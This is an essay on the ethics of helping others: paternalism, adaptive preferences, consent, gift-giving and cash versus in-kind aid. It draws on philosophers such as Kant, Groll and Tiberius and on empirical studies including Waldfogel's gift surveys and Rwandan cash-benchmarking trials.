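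The argument also comes up in debates about whether to give poor people cash or goods. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects that cash benefits are the recipients' own income, not aid. He argues that if it is bad to spend income on monuments, the state should forbid everyone to do it, including people who earned the money. His objection assumes that society owes people the money, so it has little bearing on a private gift like the one in the office, where the man doesn't owe his colleague thirty euros.

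Giving food may not make much difference anyway. Suppose the man has 200 euros a month and spends 120 on food and 80 on stone. If a donor gives him groceries worth 50 euros, he can spend 70 on food and 130 on stone, and eat as he did before. The donor can be sure of improving his diet only by giving him more food than he would otherwise have bought and making sure he doesn't sell it.

### Wants that shrink to fit

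People who have never had much may stop wanting more. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster compared them to Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call wants shaped this way *adaptive preferences*.

Amartya Sen discussed a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so Sen doubted that they were really so much healthier and thought they had learned to expect less. The survey asked about health, not wants, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences, but someone who doesn't think of herself as ill is unlikely to ask for a doctor.

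A helper who gave people only what they wanted would send the doctor to the widowers, and would tend to do least for people who had learned from their circumstances to ask for little. Giving them information might not change this. A woman may know exactly what she could do if she learned to read, and still feel that reading is not for people like her.

Adapting one's wishes to what is possible can also be sensible. A violinist who realises that she will never play professionally, and comes to love playing at home, is probably better off for it. Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their wishes from people whose wishes shrink without their noticing. A helper who meets them afterwards may struggle to tell which has happened.

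Critics think outsiders often get this wrong. Uma Narayan discussed women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who wore veils and lived largely in seclusion. Many of them found the veil uncomfortable and regretted the limits on their education and movement, but they also valued the respect that modesty brought and knew the consequences of defiance. They wanted the best of a poor set of options, though an outsider might conclude that they had simply absorbed their community's ideas about women. If a helper pressed them to give up the veil, they might lose that respect and gain nothing.

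Non-disabled people make a similar judgement about disability. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people, and 54 per cent of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. As Elizabeth Barnes has argued, the explanation that they have merely adapted already assumes that disability makes people's lives worse, so it can't be used to show that it does.

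The same reasoning applies to the widows. Showing that their contentment was a poor guide to their health requires other evidence that they were ill, such as a medical examination. Without such evidence, a helper who suspects an adaptive preference may just be disagreeing with the person they want to help.

By changing the circumstances, a helper can sometimes find out why someone takes so little. If a mother always takes the smallest portion, she may have lost the habit of wanting food, or she may be hungry and want her children to eat first. The helper could bring enough for the whole family and see whether she eats more. If she doesn't, he still won't know why, but he has helped the children and hasn't overruled her.

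### When people restrict other people's choices

Carlsmith thought helpers always impose their own will to some extent. If so, a helper who says he is going by what is good for someone may be going by his own tastes. *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) tested whether people do this.

At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 people decided which options to make available to another participant. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and taking more at once meant getting less in total. One menu looked like this:

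| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 0 euros | 15 euros |
| Middle | 2 euros | 12 euros |
| Least patient | 4 euros | 2 euros |

The deciders could withhold up to two of the three options, and their pay didn't depend on what they withheld. They could express an opinion without removing an option, by sending the recipient a message or marking an option with a warning. The recipient ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and received the available option he had ranked highest. Withholding an option therefore couldn't spare him effort or temptation.

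Deciders withheld the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient 5 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent of deciders never withheld anything. When deciders did withhold an option, they said in 65 per cent of cases that this made the recipient better off, and in 26 per cent that it made him worse off. One decider wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

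The people who intervened seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. An economist might guess that they were protecting him from the lure of immediate cash, but they did not intervene less when the researchers postponed every payment by a week.

Several days earlier, the deciders had made similar choices for themselves, such as whether to take 8 euros soon or wait up to six months for 10. Among those who restricted others, the most patient let the recipient take about 1.04 euros less on the day than the least patient did. The largest possible difference was 5 euros. Ambuehl and colleagues also had everyone pick a single option for the recipient, and the gap between the most and least patient was then 1.59 euros among the restrictors and 1.66 among all the deciders. So people who never withheld anything had ideas about what was good for others that matched their own preferences just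 as closely as the restrictors' ideas did.

The deciders also overestimated how much other people's choices would resemble their own, and this led patient people to restrict more than they realised. On average, the restrictors expected to change the choices of about 10 per cent of recipients, however patient they were, but the patient ones affected more people because their rules were stricter. Nearly 30 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people they would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Telling deciders how others had chosen didn't weaken the link between their own preferences and their restrictions.

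The deciders did take some account of the recipient. They let a recipient who described himself as impatient and happy about it take about 31 cents more on the day than one who was impatient and often regretted it. That is roughly half the 61-cent difference between the most and least patient deciders when everyone is included, though the menus differed.

The pattern extended to real policies. Smokers in the study were less likely to support a higher tobacco tax in Switzerland, where they didn't live, and people who often drank heavily were less likely to support a higher alcohol tax there.

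These results are good evidence for the charge where people disagree about how to live, but much weaker evidence where needs are concerned. Nobody in Cologne needed a particular mixture of payments, whereas a doctor prescribes insulin because the patient needs it. The results also don't show that the restrictions were bad for anyone, since 15 euros later may well be better than 6 euros in total, and Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on that. Still, a helper should be wary when he concludes that living as he does would be good for someone else.

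### Going by what people value

Tiberius takes a position between the needs view and the preference view, holding that helpers should start from what a person values. Valuing something involves more than preferring it. A woman who values being a parent, for example, plans time with her child, enjoys it, is disappointed if she misses a ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how her life is going.

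On Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds by the standards of her values, provided that they suit her emotionally, she can realise them together, and she sees them as making her life go well. Someone with anorexia may value thinness above all, but that value conflicts with her health and eventually with everything else she cares about. A helper can therefore conclude that the value is bad for her without appealing to his own values.

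According to Tiberius, a helper has to find out what the person's most important values are, how well she is fulfilling them, and whether that is likely to last. Tiberius describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels but has no talent for it. A helper who went by Jane's preferences might pay for another writing course, and one who looked only for unmet needs might find nothing wrong. Tiberius would have the helper consider whether Jane could be creative in some other way. But if she is never going to give up her dream, trying to talk her out of it may do no good.

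The best way to help also depends on who the helper is. On an Oxford ethics blog, Tiberius describes a friend, Liam, who is about to marry a controlling man. Liam's therapist can probably be blunt with him. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he will suspect her motives, and she may help most by saying nothing. His friends can perhaps talk to him about how the relationship affects other things he cares about, if they are careful.

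Tiberius sets four conditions for setting aside what someone currently values:

- Her values are truly harmful to her.
- She is able to change them.
- The helper has the right relationship with her, which depends on trust, intimacy, his skill at raising difficult subjects, and how far they share their lives.
- He knows enough to judge all this.

These conditions are stricter for more intrusive help, so force requires much more justification than advice. They also rule out some people who know the recipient very well. Divorced partners, for example, may understand each other better than anyone else, but they can no longer assume they have each other's interests at heart.

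Even a close friend can misjudge what someone values. Joe is a gay evangelical Christian whose church condemns homosexuality, and his friend Tiberius would be inclined to talk him into joining another church. But Joe may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned, or he may not care much about romance. The suggestion might also convince him that Tiberius doesn't understand his faith, and he has few other people to talk to.

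Tiberius thinks that most help, such as relieving pain, illness or poverty, does not require first investigating what a person values, because almost everyone values health and enjoyment. In these cases Tiberius recommends the same help as the needs view, but holds that it benefits the person because it serves what she herself cares about.

The theory has more difficulty with adaptive preferences. If a woman's values have all narrowed to match her limited opportunities, they may suit her, fit with one another and be easy to realise. Tiberius could reply that she would have more to value in a life with wider opportunities. But to use this reply, a helper must compare how well she does by her present values with how well she would do by values she might acquire, and Tiberius accepts that there is no precise way to rank such lives.

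Governments can't get to know people as a friend can. In 2015 Daniel Haybron and Tiberius argued that, out of respect for persons, welfare policies shouldn't assume any particular theory of welfare but should promote what the intended beneficiaries see as good for them, whether that is pleasure or excellence. Only values that people think bear on their own welfare would count, so Carlsmith's wish for a distant Utopia might not count. Babies have no such values, so a government would need some other basis for vaccinating them. And if the women in a district didn't see schooling as good for them, the government would have no reason under this proposal to build them a school for the sake of their welfare, though it might still owe them one as a matter of justice.

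## The view that people should decide how they are helped

A man may know exactly how his wife will vote, but he isn't entitled to fill in her ballot. Some philosophers think helping is similar. In their view, a recipient should have a say in how others help her, even if they already know what she wants or what would be best for her, because the decision is hers.

People usually ask questions to find something out. If the man in the office wants to know whether his colleague drinks wine, one of her friends can tell him. But her friends can't give him permission to pay off her debts, however well they know her. If he became much better at guessing what she wanted, he could stop asking about wine, but he would still need her permission to pay her debts.

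### Kant on benefiting other people

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that everyone has a duty to promote other people's happiness, but he recognised no duty to make them better people. Baron and Fahmy write in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that he thought a person becomes better by setting her own ends according to her own idea of duty, which nobody can do for her.

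Kant thought that a helper has to go by the recipient's own concept of happiness, and so can't benefit her by forcing a gift on her. He made an exception for young children and the insane. Baron and Fahmy add that adults may promote ends a child doesn't yet endorse, such as being able to have a satisfying career, so that the child can later set and pursue ends of its own.

But a helper doesn't have to do whatever the recipient asks. Kant allowed the helper to refuse the recipient things that she thinks will make her happy but he doesn't, unless she has a right to them. He also mustn't help her pursue immoral ends or tempt her into something that would later trouble her conscience. Suppose the colleague would be equally happy with a concert ticket or a session with a fortune-teller. The man in the office can buy the ticket because he thinks fortune-telling is a waste of money. But he can't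 give her a course of history lectures she doesn't want and claim that he has made her happy according to his own, better idea of happiness.

A giver doesn't have to ask someone what makes her happy, since he might learn it from her friends. Kant even thought it better to give in complete secrecy if possible, because open generosity can humble the recipient. But someone who doesn't know about a gift can't refuse it, so this advice is hard to reconcile with his objection to forced gifts.

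### Sharing another person's ends

In "Against Beneficence" (2008), the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan criticised the idea that loving someone means trying to promote what you think is good for them. This may suit a parent with a small child, but it is a condescending way to treat an adult. Ebels-Duggan proposed that people who love each other should share each other's ends.

Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello, and her husband believes, perhaps rightly, that she would get more out of painting. If his task were to promote her good, he would have a reason to steer her towards painting. But on Ebels-Duggan's account, her decision gives him a reason to help with the cello. He should trust her judgement that it is worth learning and let her choose among the many things worth doing. He can still tell her what he thinks about painting.

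Like the man at the cupboard, the husband needs to know what she is trying to do. But he goes by her goal because she chose it, whereas the man at the cupboard could treat it as a convenient sign of what would benefit her, and would not have needed it if he had known her whole utility function.

Velleman had a related worry about love, that someone whose love consisted of urges to care, share and please would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, defend the opposite view, that love has to include care for the other person's good. They draw on Søren Kierkegaard and the later Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who argued that people always have some power over one another, even if only to spoil someone's mood, and must use it for the other's good.

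Darwall's depressed man, who would rather sleep alone than see his friends, is a difficult case for Ebels-Duggan's account. He may have few ends left to share, and a friend who shared only those might leave him in bed. Caring about the man's good gives the friend a reason to knock on his door, but it doesn't settle when the friend should stop. Kierkegaard's answer to this problem depends on his beliefs about a person's relationship with God, so it won't help people who don't share them.

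### Doing what someone wants, but as one's own decision

Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that a helper can do what someone wants, because he wants it, and still fail to respect him. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the operation and refuses it. His doctor weighs the good the tube would do against his dislike of the idea, and concludes he would be better off without it. She then tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly reply that it wasn't her decision to make.

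The doctor has treated Bob's refusal as one consideration about what is good for him, though a weighty one. If she puts the benefit of the tube at 10 and the harm of going against his wishes at 12, she leaves him alone. But if a better tube raised the benefit to 15, then by the same reasoning she should operate, even though Bob was still refusing. Groll thinks Bob's refusal should instead work like an order from someone entitled to give it. It should settle the matter, and the doctor shouldn't weigh his good at all, although she can still try to change his mind. Groll calls a person's will "substantially decisive" when it merely outweighs everything else, and "structurally decisive" when it settles the matter in this way.

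Groll contrasts a demand with an expert's claim. The more evidence there is that the expert is wrong, the less reason we have to believe him, but a demand can still give us reason to obey it even if we know that no good will come of doing so. Bob's refusal is therefore more than evidence about what would be good for him, and the doctor can't replace it with better evidence.

Carl needs the same tube and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks, and suspects his doctor of a conspiracy. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so a surrogate must decide for him. She may still decide against the tube because he so clearly doesn't want it. Forcing it on him could do more harm than good, and Groll thinks shaping his own life may be part of what is good for him, even if he can't do it fully. The surrogate can tell Carl that she decided against the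 tube because he doesn't want it, and in his case this isn't disrespectful.

Many advocates for disabled people would object that Carl might be able to decide for himself with help. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to explain what they are asking for. A supporter explains the options and helps the person express a choice, which then settles the matter. A surrogate makes the decision herself, however closely she follows the person's wishes. The supporter needs to know how to make the options clear to the person and how to understand the answer, but needn't know which option is best. Barclay argues that for some people with severe or profound cognitive disabilities, having a surrogate decide can express more respect than treating them as if they had decided.

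On Groll's definition, a helper is paternalistic if he acts for someone's good without treating her will as settling the matter. This could make birthday presents paternalistic, since the recipient hasn't asked for them. Groll replies that givers usually rely on tacit permission, which the recipient can withdraw. Someone who keeps buying a friend presents she hates no longer has that permission.

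### Which decisions are hers

Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism needn't involve interfering with anyone. In an example that Barclay retells, a man refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because he thinks she asks for help too often and would become more confident if she did it alone. He doesn't restrict her liberty, but he substitutes his judgement for hers about something that is properly up to her, on the grounds that his is better.

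His motive makes the difference. If he had refused because he wanted his Saturday free, he would have been making a decision about his own time. Similarly, a vegetarian who won't fetch a friend a hamburger may be following his own conscience, while someone who refuses because he thinks she should watch her weight is making her decision for her. Kant allowed helpers to refuse things they think won't make the recipient happy, but Shiffrin's account suggests that some of these refusals are paternalistic.

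Shiffrin also denied that a paternalist must be concerned with the other person's welfare. He may only think that he can carry out her plans better than she can. Suppose a woman gives her brother 500 euros to pass on to a rainforest charity, and he sends it to another one that protects more forest per euro. He has served her preference for more forest, perhaps better than she would have, but he has ignored her choice of charity. A helper can therefore know someone's preferences and act on them while still overriding her decision about how to pursue them.

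The extent of this authority is less clear. Groll imagines two employers. Eleanor bans trans fats from the staff canteen for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella's employees ask for the same ban for their health, and she introduces it because they have persuaded her that it would be good for them. Neither employer treats the employees' wishes as settling the matter. If adults always have authority over their own good, both employers have done wrong, yet only Eleanor seems to have. Groll suggests that Eleanor's reason for not letting her employees decide explains the difference. She thinks they can judge well but probably won't, so she corrects them.

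Groll thinks that Eleanor could permissibly have banned trans fats to save money. The employees would get the same lunches either way, so the suggestion has the odd consequence that his complaint is about her attitude towards them rather than anything they lose. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, describes Groll as defending the view that paternalism towards competent adults always violates a right. In his 2012 article, Groll was less sure, and thought that talk of rights seemed out of place in a canteen.

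Groll also leaves open the more serious question of why it would be wrong to intervene when the helper is right that the other person is about to choose badly. If the reason is that people usually know best what is good for them, it applies only until somebody knows better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* discusses the idea that making one's own decisions is part of a good life. That would explain why Bob loses something when the doctor decides for him, but the benefit of a good enough tube could still outweigh that loss. Someone who thinks people should decide how they are helped therefore has to say that adults are entitled to run their own lives whether or not it does them good. The ballot example makes this plausible, although the wife's vote also affects other people, and her husband would be breaking a rule that protects everyone.

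### Patients who can't answer

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman who will bleed to death without an operation. The surgeon knows nothing about her, and she cannot consent or refuse. Almost everyone thinks he should operate. Those who believe that people should decide how they are helped have to explain why he may operate without her consent.

He could say that he presumes her consent. To do this he needs to know what most people would want in her position, and to have no sign that she is different. This is usually easy, since most people want to live. But predicting that she would say yes isn't the same as her saying it, just as the husband's certainty about his wife's vote isn't a vote. Presumed consent works well as evidence that the operation would help her, but less well as a form of permission.

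The surgeon could also appeal to the patient's best interests. He then needs to know her medical condition, what the operation will do for her, and enough about welfare to be sure surviving it is good for her. Groll's account allows this. She has no will on the matter for him to follow, and his reason for operating isn't that he expects her to choose badly. By Groll's definition he still acts paternalistically, but not disrespectfully.

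A surgeon can't use a patient's unconsciousness as an excuse for not getting her consent. Groll says that Bob's doctor couldn't avoid the charge of paternalism by operating before Bob had heard about the tube. In a similar real case from Minnesota, Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. In 1905 the state's Supreme Court held that he had needed her consent, because there was no emergency. Even if operating on the left ear was better for her, he could have waited until she woke up and asked.

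If the patient made her wishes known beforehand, the surgeon may not have to rely on either justification. He needs to know what she decided, whether she was competent at the time, and whether she meant her decision to cover this situation. A doctor in Ontario gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a road accident, although she carried a card identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness who wanted no blood. The transfusion may well have saved her life. She sued, and in 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld an award of 20,000 dollars. The doctor could learn from the card that she had already made the decision, though he could learn hardly anything about her medical interests from it.

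A person's earlier wishes can be out of date. Groll mentions a dispute about people with advanced dementia who had left instructions, while they were well, to refuse treatment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the values they held when they were competent. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, thought that doctors should sometimes set the instructions aside if the person's present life still offers reasonable pleasure and satisfaction. Groll doesn't settle the dispute, and the idea of authority doesn't settle it either, because each side can claim to be listening to the patient.

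The law often combines these justifications. Barclay notes that Britain's Mental Capacity Act of 2005 requires anyone who decides for another person to find out that person's past and present wishes, feelings and beliefs. Deciding in someone's best interests under this law therefore involves knowing much more about her than a blood test can show, at least when there is time to ask.

An example from John Stuart Mill suggests another way to justify the emergency operation. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. People who think he should decide for himself can still hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and wants to cross, they have to let him. Similarly, the operation keeps the woman alive to make her own decisions, and she can refuse further treatment when she wakes up. This justification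 is weaker for an amputation, which can't be reversed, so in that case the surgeon should do only what can't wait.

### Help that people notice, and help that they don't

Psychologists have studied how people react to help that they didn't ask for or couldn't easily refuse. A 1998 study by Jason Newsom and Richard Schulz looked at 276 older people with physical disabilities who were cared for by their husbands or wives. Nearly 40 per cent reported some distress at the help they received, and those who were more distressed tended to be more depressed a year later. But the study covered help in general, so people may have disliked needing help or being helped clumsily, rather than having no say in it.

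An experiment by Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer (1982) is more informative about imposed help. Nursing home residents practised a jigsaw puzzle while a researcher actively helped some of them and only encouraged others. When they later worked alone, the residents who had received help did worse than those who had received only encouragement. They may have concluded that they couldn't manage, or they may have had less practice at doing the puzzle themselves.

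People don't always complain about unwanted help, perhaps because others think less of them when they do. In a study by Katie Wang and colleagues (2015), participants read about a blind person who received patronising help, and judged the person less favourably for objecting than for going along with it. A helper who has never heard an objection therefore can't be sure that nobody minded.

If noticing help can be unpleasant, people may be better off not noticing it. Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler (2000) studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination, which law graduates must pass to practise. Every day for about a month, the examinees recorded whether they had received support, and their partners recorded whether they had given any. The examinees tended to be less depressed after support that only their partners reported. Support that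 the examinees noticed was associated, if anything, with feeling worse. Perhaps it reminded them of the examination or suggested that they weren't coping. Their partners may also have comforted them more openly on bad days, although the researchers adjusted for the previous day's mood.

Bolger and Amarel (2007) tested the idea in experiments, which rule out that explanation. Students expecting to give a speech received support from another participant, who was secretly working with the researchers. The students became less upset when the support was disguised, for example as a remark to somebody else, than when it was openly meant for them.

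Later studies found that visible support isn't always worse. In a diary study by Natalya Maisel and Shelly Gable (2009), support that people noticed went along with better moods when they felt their partner had understood them. Yuthika Girme, Nickola Overall and Jeffry Simpson (2013) filmed couples discussing their personal goals. Visible emotional support seemed to help people who were upset during the conversation, but not people who weren't. Disguised support made no difference to how recipients felt about the conversation, though those who received more of it made more progress towards their goals over the following year. Whether to hide help seems to depend on the recipient's state of mind, so a helper who hides it still needs to know the recipient.

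These findings are a problem for the view that help can't benefit an adult unless she has agreed to it. The philosopher Eva Kittay holds that care is good only if the recipient endorses it, explicitly or implicitly. An examinee who doesn't notice that her husband has taken over the cooking can hardly endorse it, yet she may be better off. Engster (2026) raises a different objection, that Kittay's condition doesn't reliably distinguish good care from bad or protect people from paternalistic abuse. This seems right, since someone who has learned to expect very little may endorse poor care.

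Cases where someone is helped without being consulted are a much smaller problem for the claim that people should have a say in how they are helped. Groll imagines Ernest, whose friend Sabina is secretly paying off his debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, and he would be very upset to find out. If he never does, he may sleep better for the rest of his life, so Sabina's help works. Now suppose a neighbour copied a woman's key and let himself in every afternoon while she was out to water her plants. His help might work too, since the plants would thrive, but she would still have grounds for complaint even if she never found out.

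The husband who quietly cooks dinner is in a different position from both of them, because couples usually leave each other free to do such things. People can also agree in advance to be helped secretly. An examinee might tell her husband in May to take over whatever he can in July and not to mention it. Groll considers a version of the story where Ernest would like Sabina to pay without consulting him, because he is too embarrassed to ask. Groll thinks her attitude is still paternalistic if she pays without considering what Ernest wants. If she knew about his embarrassment and kept quiet because of it, she would be following his wishes. Without that knowledge, she could only guess whether he would mind finding out, and a wrong guess about his debts would matter much more than one about dinner.

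## How well helpers guess: gifts, aid and medical decisions

One bad choice, like the present Billy's grandmother picked, doesn't show how often people guess wrong. A helper who wants to give people what they prefer can usually do so without asking if most guesses are good, but may do better to ask, or to give them money and let them choose, if most are bad. Researchers have compared helpers' choices with recipients' own in three areas where people often guess: presents, aid to poor households, and treatment for patients who can't speak for themselves.

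### What presents are worth to the people who get them

Suppose an aunt pays 50 euros for a jumper, and her nephew would have been just as happy with 30 euros in cash. Economists call the 20-euro difference a deadweight loss, because nobody gets that value. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) tried to measure this loss by asking Yale students about their holiday presents.

In the first survey, 86 students estimated how much givers had spent in total on their presents and how much they would have paid for the same things themselves, ignoring sentimental value. The averages were 438 and 313 dollars. In the second, 58 students described 278 presents and named the amount of cash they would find as good as each one. People usually want more for something they own than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel expected this question to produce higher values, and it did. The presents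 had cost about 509 dollars per student and were worth 462 to them. Excluding gifts of cash, the average present was worth 84 per cent of its price. Waldfogel concluded that givers waste between a tenth and a third of what they spend.

The second survey also recorded who had given each present.

| Giver | Presents other than cash | Average value as a share of price | Share of all presents that were cash or gift certificates |
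|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 99% | 6% |
| Partner | 8 | 92% | 0% |
| Parent | 113 | 87% | 10% |
| Brother or sister | 49 | 86% | 6% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparent | 15 | 63% | 42% |

Two presents that students valued at more than three times their price raised the figure for friends, and the figure for partners comes from only eight presents. The gap between parents and grandparents is more convincing. Many grandparents seem to know that they are poor guessers, since they gave cash far more often than anyone else.

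Other economists soon got very different results. In 1996 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported that people valued their presents, on average, well above cost. In 1998 John List and Jason Shogren used a real-money auction to measure how much students would accept for presents they had received, and estimated that the students valued the presents at 21 to 35 per cent above their price. Bradley Ruffle and Orit Tykocinski later traced some of the disagreement between the surveys to the wording of the questions.

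The dispute is partly about sentimental value, which Waldfogel told students to ignore. Suppose a man's daughter knits him a scarf from wool that cost 20 euros. It is worth 15 euros to him as a scarf, and another 25 because she made it. An estimate of whether presents waste money should count all 40 euros, because she has created value even if she guessed badly about whether he wears scarves. Waldfogel's question seems better for judging how well givers guess, though the students may have found it hard to price a present without considering who gave it.

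The students also had to estimate the prices, and guessing too high would have exaggerated the losses. And people don't always choose well for themselves, so comparing presents with their own purchases is probably a fairer measure of the value lost when givers guess. Waldfogel did this in a study published in 2005 and found that people's own purchases gave them 10 to 18 per cent more value per dollar spent. That is a real loss, but most presents still give the recipient most of what the money could have bought.

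### Presents people ask for

A recipient can spare the giver some guessing by saying what she would like. In *Give them what they want*, Gino and Flynn (2011) report five studies in which recipients appreciated presents they had requested more than presents they hadn't. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally. They thought a present they had chosen themselves would seem more thoughtful, but recipients found such presents less thoughtful than givers expected.

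According to Stanford GSB (2011), the first study surveyed people about wedding presents they had given or received, some from the couple's gift registry and others the guests' own ideas. These two kinds of present may also differ in other ways, such as price. In one of the later experiments, recipients made online wish lists and givers either picked from the list or chose something else, which makes the comparison fairer.

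According to a blog post about the research, *Are the best gifts surprises or things the recipient specifically asks for?*, givers were more willing to buy what recipients had asked for when they named a single thing instead of offering a list. Givers also expected recipients to like money less than a requested present, but recipients preferred money.

Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four papers. She denies misconduct, and the gift paper was not one of the four, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone. Other research is consistent with it. Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015) found that givers tend to choose presents that suit one person very closely but have few uses, while recipients would prefer something more flexible. If the man in the office asks his colleague what she wants for her birthday, she will probably mind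 less than he expects.

### Imagining what someone thinks, and asking

A helper who doesn't ask what someone wants might try to imagine being in their place. Most people think this works. For *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described some of their experiments to 336 people, and about two thirds predicted that participants would judge others more accurately if they imagined being them.

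Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments in which people tried to read faces, spot lies, or predict which films and jokes someone would like. Imagining the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate overall. It tended to make them rely less on their own point of view, but they replaced it with something no better.

The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about having old-fashioned tastes. Some participants could use any method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements, then made their predictions away from their partner.

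| What participants did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone picking numbers at random would get about 2.9 right. Even the people who had asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right, because they had to turn a spoken answer into a number. On average they missed by less than one point on the scale, compared with about one and a half for people using any method. Few decisions about helping require an exact answer. For example, a man booking a trip to Paris doesn't need to know whether his wife likes the city "very much" or "quite a lot".

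People who had asked about half the statements guessed better only on that half. Eyal and colleagues had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated, so learning a partner's view of the police didn't help them guess her taste in holidays. Real preferences are often more closely related.

The groups rated their confidence between 6.7 and 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, with no reliable differences between them. People who had just heard the answers were hardly more confident than people who had made them up. A later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, also recommends asking, and adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works.

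Eyal and colleagues point out a limit to these findings. Everyone in the experiments was already trying to predict what somebody else thought, whereas in everyday life people often forget to try. Imagining his colleague's point of view might remind the man in the office that she doesn't drink, but only if he already knew. Yudkowsky gave a related warning in 2009 against "other-optimizing", his word for pushing what has worked for oneself on other people.

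### Cash, and what donors choose instead

A charity that gives a family seeds or cooking lessons is guessing what would do them good, whereas giving money, which serves many purposes, leaves the choice to them. If the two kinds of aid cost the same, comparing their results shows how much more or less the charity's guess helped than letting families choose.

Matching the cost of cash grants to that of an aid programme is hard because nobody knows exactly what the programme costs until it is over. In *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) addressed this in Rwanda by giving cash in several amounts. They then fitted a line through the results to estimate what cash would have achieved at the programme's exact final cost.

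The programme, called Gikuriro, aimed to improve the nutrition of mothers and small children. It taught families about food, hygiene and farming, handed out seeds and small animals, and set up savings groups. The trial covered 248 villages and focused on poor households with young children or a pregnant woman. Seventy-four villages got the programme, 100 got cash, and 74 got neither until the trial was over. Households given cash also received a leaflet about child nutrition, but they could spend the money as they pleased.

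After about a year, neither the programme nor cash grants costing the same, about 124 dollars per household, had measurably improved children's growth, the variety of families' diets, or anaemia. Households in the programme had roughly doubled their savings, which the programme was designed to encourage, but they consumed about 19 per cent less than they would have with cash. Cash would also have reduced households' debts by 73 per cent and raised the value of their tools, livestock and other productive assets by 30 per cent.

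The savings groups paid about 5 per cent interest a year, while small lenders charged 22 per cent on average and informal lenders sometimes charged more than 60. A family that owes 50 dollars at 22 per cent and puts its next 50 dollars into a savings group will pay 11 dollars in interest over the year and earn 2.50. About a third of the households had both debts and savings when the trial began. A donor who counted only savings would therefore conclude that the programme had worked better than cash, although many families could do better by paying off their debts, and many of those given cash did so.

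The comparison has some weaknesses. The programme started late, so households had taken part for only eight or nine months, compared with about twelve for those given cash. McIntosh and Zeitlin also didn't ask people whether they would have preferred the programme or the cash. What families do with money is good evidence of what they prefer, but some might have valued the lessons for reasons that aren't reflected in their consumption or assets.

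A much larger cash transfer, costing 517 dollars per household, did improve diets and made children slightly taller for their age. This shows that more money does more good, but because the trial did not test an equally expensive version of the programme, it doesn't show that cash is the better way to spend that amount.

The same economists, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), compared cash with job training for poor young Rwandans in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program*. They found that the training increased working hours, assets, savings and people's satisfaction with their lives. Cash grants of equal cost improved all of these and also raised income and consumption. The training did better than cash only at teaching people about business.

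Goods sometimes do better than cash, particularly when the donor cares most about food. *The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers* (Hoddinott, Sandström and Upton, 2014) reports a trial in eastern Niger in which households given food baskets ate more and better than households given cash. The households with cash spent more on farming supplies. Which helped more depends on whether one judges by that season's meals or by what the families thought most worth buying, and they may have been thinking of the next season's meals.

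This argument works less well for children. A baby doesn't decide how her parents spend a cash transfer, so their choices show their own preferences and, at most, their guess about what is good for her. A donor who knows more about infant nutrition than they do may guess better. Manley and Alderman (2025) combined 26 estimates in *Do Cash Transfer Programmes Affect Child Anaemia?* and found that cash alone had practically no effect on anaemia in children.

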